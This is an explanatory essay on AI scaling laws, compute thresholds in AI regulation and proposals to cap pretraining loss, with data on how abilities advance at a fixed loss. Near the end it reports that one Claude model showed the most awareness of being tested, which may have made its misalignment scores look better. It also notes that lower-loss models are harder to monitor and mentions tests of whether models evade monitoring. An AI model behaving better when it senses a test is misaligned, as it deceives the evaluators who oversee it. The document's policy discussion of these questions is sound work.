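In *AI scaling myths* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people had mistaken a predictable loss for predictable usefulness. Scaling laws predict perplexity, they wrote, and "perplexity is more or less irrelevant to end users", who care about what a model can do. No law predicts which abilities will appear with more scale. Later work by Lourie and colleagues supports them on this point, finding that only 39% of the tasks examined improved smoothly as loss fell. Lower loss may still be useful, though, and OpenAI's recent results in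 mathematics came from models with much lower loss than GPT-4.

Sara Hooker, formerly head of research at the AI company Cohere, raises a different objection in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025): small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released only seven months earlier. By the 6ND estimate, the smaller model also took about a fifth of the compute to train. This is good evidence that an advantage gained by using more compute doesn't last long, which should worry investors. It is weaker evidence against scale itself, because Llama 3.1 405B, trained on a similar amount of text, does much better than the 8B version.

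Altman's *Three Observations* can be read as a reply to all of them. Altman accepts that a model's intelligence grows only with the logarithm of the resources put into it, which is close to Ord's own complaint, but argues that the value of each further step grows faster than its cost, and that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. So Ord and Altman mostly agree about the curve but disagree about how much the next step is worth. The evidence on that question is thin. OpenAI's revenue supports Altman's view, but the reception of GPT-4.5 shows that a model with lower loss can still sell badly.

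Efficiency gains offset part of the cost of scaling up. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, and better data and methods keep contributing another factor of 1.9 a year, effective compute would grow a millionfold in about seven years. Starting from a run of 10^26 FLOP, a run at the end of that period would cost around $700 billion at today's prices, or around $70 billion if chips kept getting cheaper at the historical rate. Both figures are far below a million times the cost of the first run, but more than any company has spent on one training run.

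### Reasons to build smaller

Developers also have some incentives to keep models and experiments small. Smaller models cost less to serve, which is a reason to train a small model for longer instead of building a larger one. Forecasts such as Marin's also let developers replace large experiments with small ones.

These savings don't seem to reduce the total compute that companies need, so a company can build smaller models and still want more data centres. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute went to research, and only a minority to the final training of released models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it, even when no single training run is especially large.

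### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have also used training compute to decide which models to regulate, because more compute has usually produced more capable models. A rule about dangerous abilities is hard to apply before a model exists, but developers can estimate compute before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires the model's developer to assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

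Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws assume more advanced AI will come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Ability scores began to rise faster at about that time, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker had argued more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for a fixed compute threshold to work.

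Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, who announced this, said that a threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expected this to cover more of Anthropic's own models than most rivals' because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. The recommendation would therefore place a burden on Anthropic, but it also advertises the company's efficiency.

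A lower threshold will go out of date too. If better data and methods cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of 1.9 a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about three and a half years. If the factor is three, this will take just over two years. Lawmakers could lower the threshold on a schedule, but each cut would cover more small developers and university groups whose models pose little risk.

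This problem is harder for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. In backslashN's Shortform (2026), backslashN worries that if 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a frontier model, including reinforcement learning, then clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be dangerous. A 10^26 FLOP run lasting 100 days needs about 12,000 chips. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that Anthropic's statement was about "most" of its models, so the largest ones may well have taken more compute.

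### Agreeing on limits to loss

One weakness of compute thresholds is that they don't account for better training recipes. If a new recipe lets a developer reach a given loss with a tenth of the compute, the model can fall below a FLOP threshold while still reaching a threshold set in loss. thezvi quotes Tenobrus, who works at METR, making roughly this argument for preferring loss to compute alone.

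In November 2026, Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Each limit would come with a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the general idea, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Forecasts would make such limits workable, because a developer could see from its small runs that a planned model would cross a limit and cancel it before paying to train it.

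Loss per token is a poor way to compare different companies' models, though. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63, and a lower limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.20 for both. OpenAI staff replied that the correction was easy and that they hadn't proposed a specific rule. The companies would also have to agree on a shared test text.

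Cheating is a more serious worry, because a developer that wants to stay above the limit has a reason to make its model's loss look worse than the model's abilities warrant. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that at once, but subtler changes would be harder to judge, such as training on a different objective or, in Kaplan's example, altering how the learning rate falls at the end of a run. Kaplan adds that no customer pays for a low pretraining loss, so spoiling it costs a company almost nothing, whereas spoiling its test scores means selling a worse product. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most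 of the alternatives.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that, under a limit, researchers would keep finding better methods that their companies weren't allowed to use in full. If somebody stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, progress could jump to nearly where it would have been without the limit. They still support the proposal, mainly because it would provide more time, but they would like it much better combined with restrictions on research into pretraining methods.

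### Abilities at a fixed loss

The objection best supported by data is that abilities keep improving when loss doesn't. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that incentives are a related problem, because companies held back in pretraining would try to get more out of reinforcement learning.

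Ivanov estimates that, with loss held fixed, scores rose at 52% of the pace set by the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The fit explained 90% of the variation in scores across models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. If the estimate also applies to the leading companies' models, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

The 52% figure may not apply under a cap, because the models in the sample came from developers who were free to improve pretraining and everything else together. Under a cap, companies would move researchers and chips to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which could raise the figure. It could also fall if those methods ran short of gains without better base models, as Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest they might. Restricting the sample to one developer's models also changed the estimate, though it stayed within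 the margins of error. Ivanov doesn't regard the result as a case against the proposal, since half speed may be the right pace.

Kaplan thinks a cap on pretraining alone could make models less safe. 机器之心 reports audit scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, for four Claude models that went through later training at the same time.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misaligned behaviour |
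|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The stronger the base model, the better it behaved. Kaplan attributes this to stronger base models generalising better from alignment training, and says heavy reinforcement learning magnifies any mistake in how developers set the rewards. The comparison covered only four models, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which could have made it look better behaved. However, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

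Anthropic's counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning. It adds scores for general ability after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would test the strongest internal models. Kaplan also endorsed a waiting period, in which a company would run safety tests on a new model for some days before using it for work on AI capabilities.

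On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If effective compute grows 7.6-fold a year, it grows by about 26% in six weeks.
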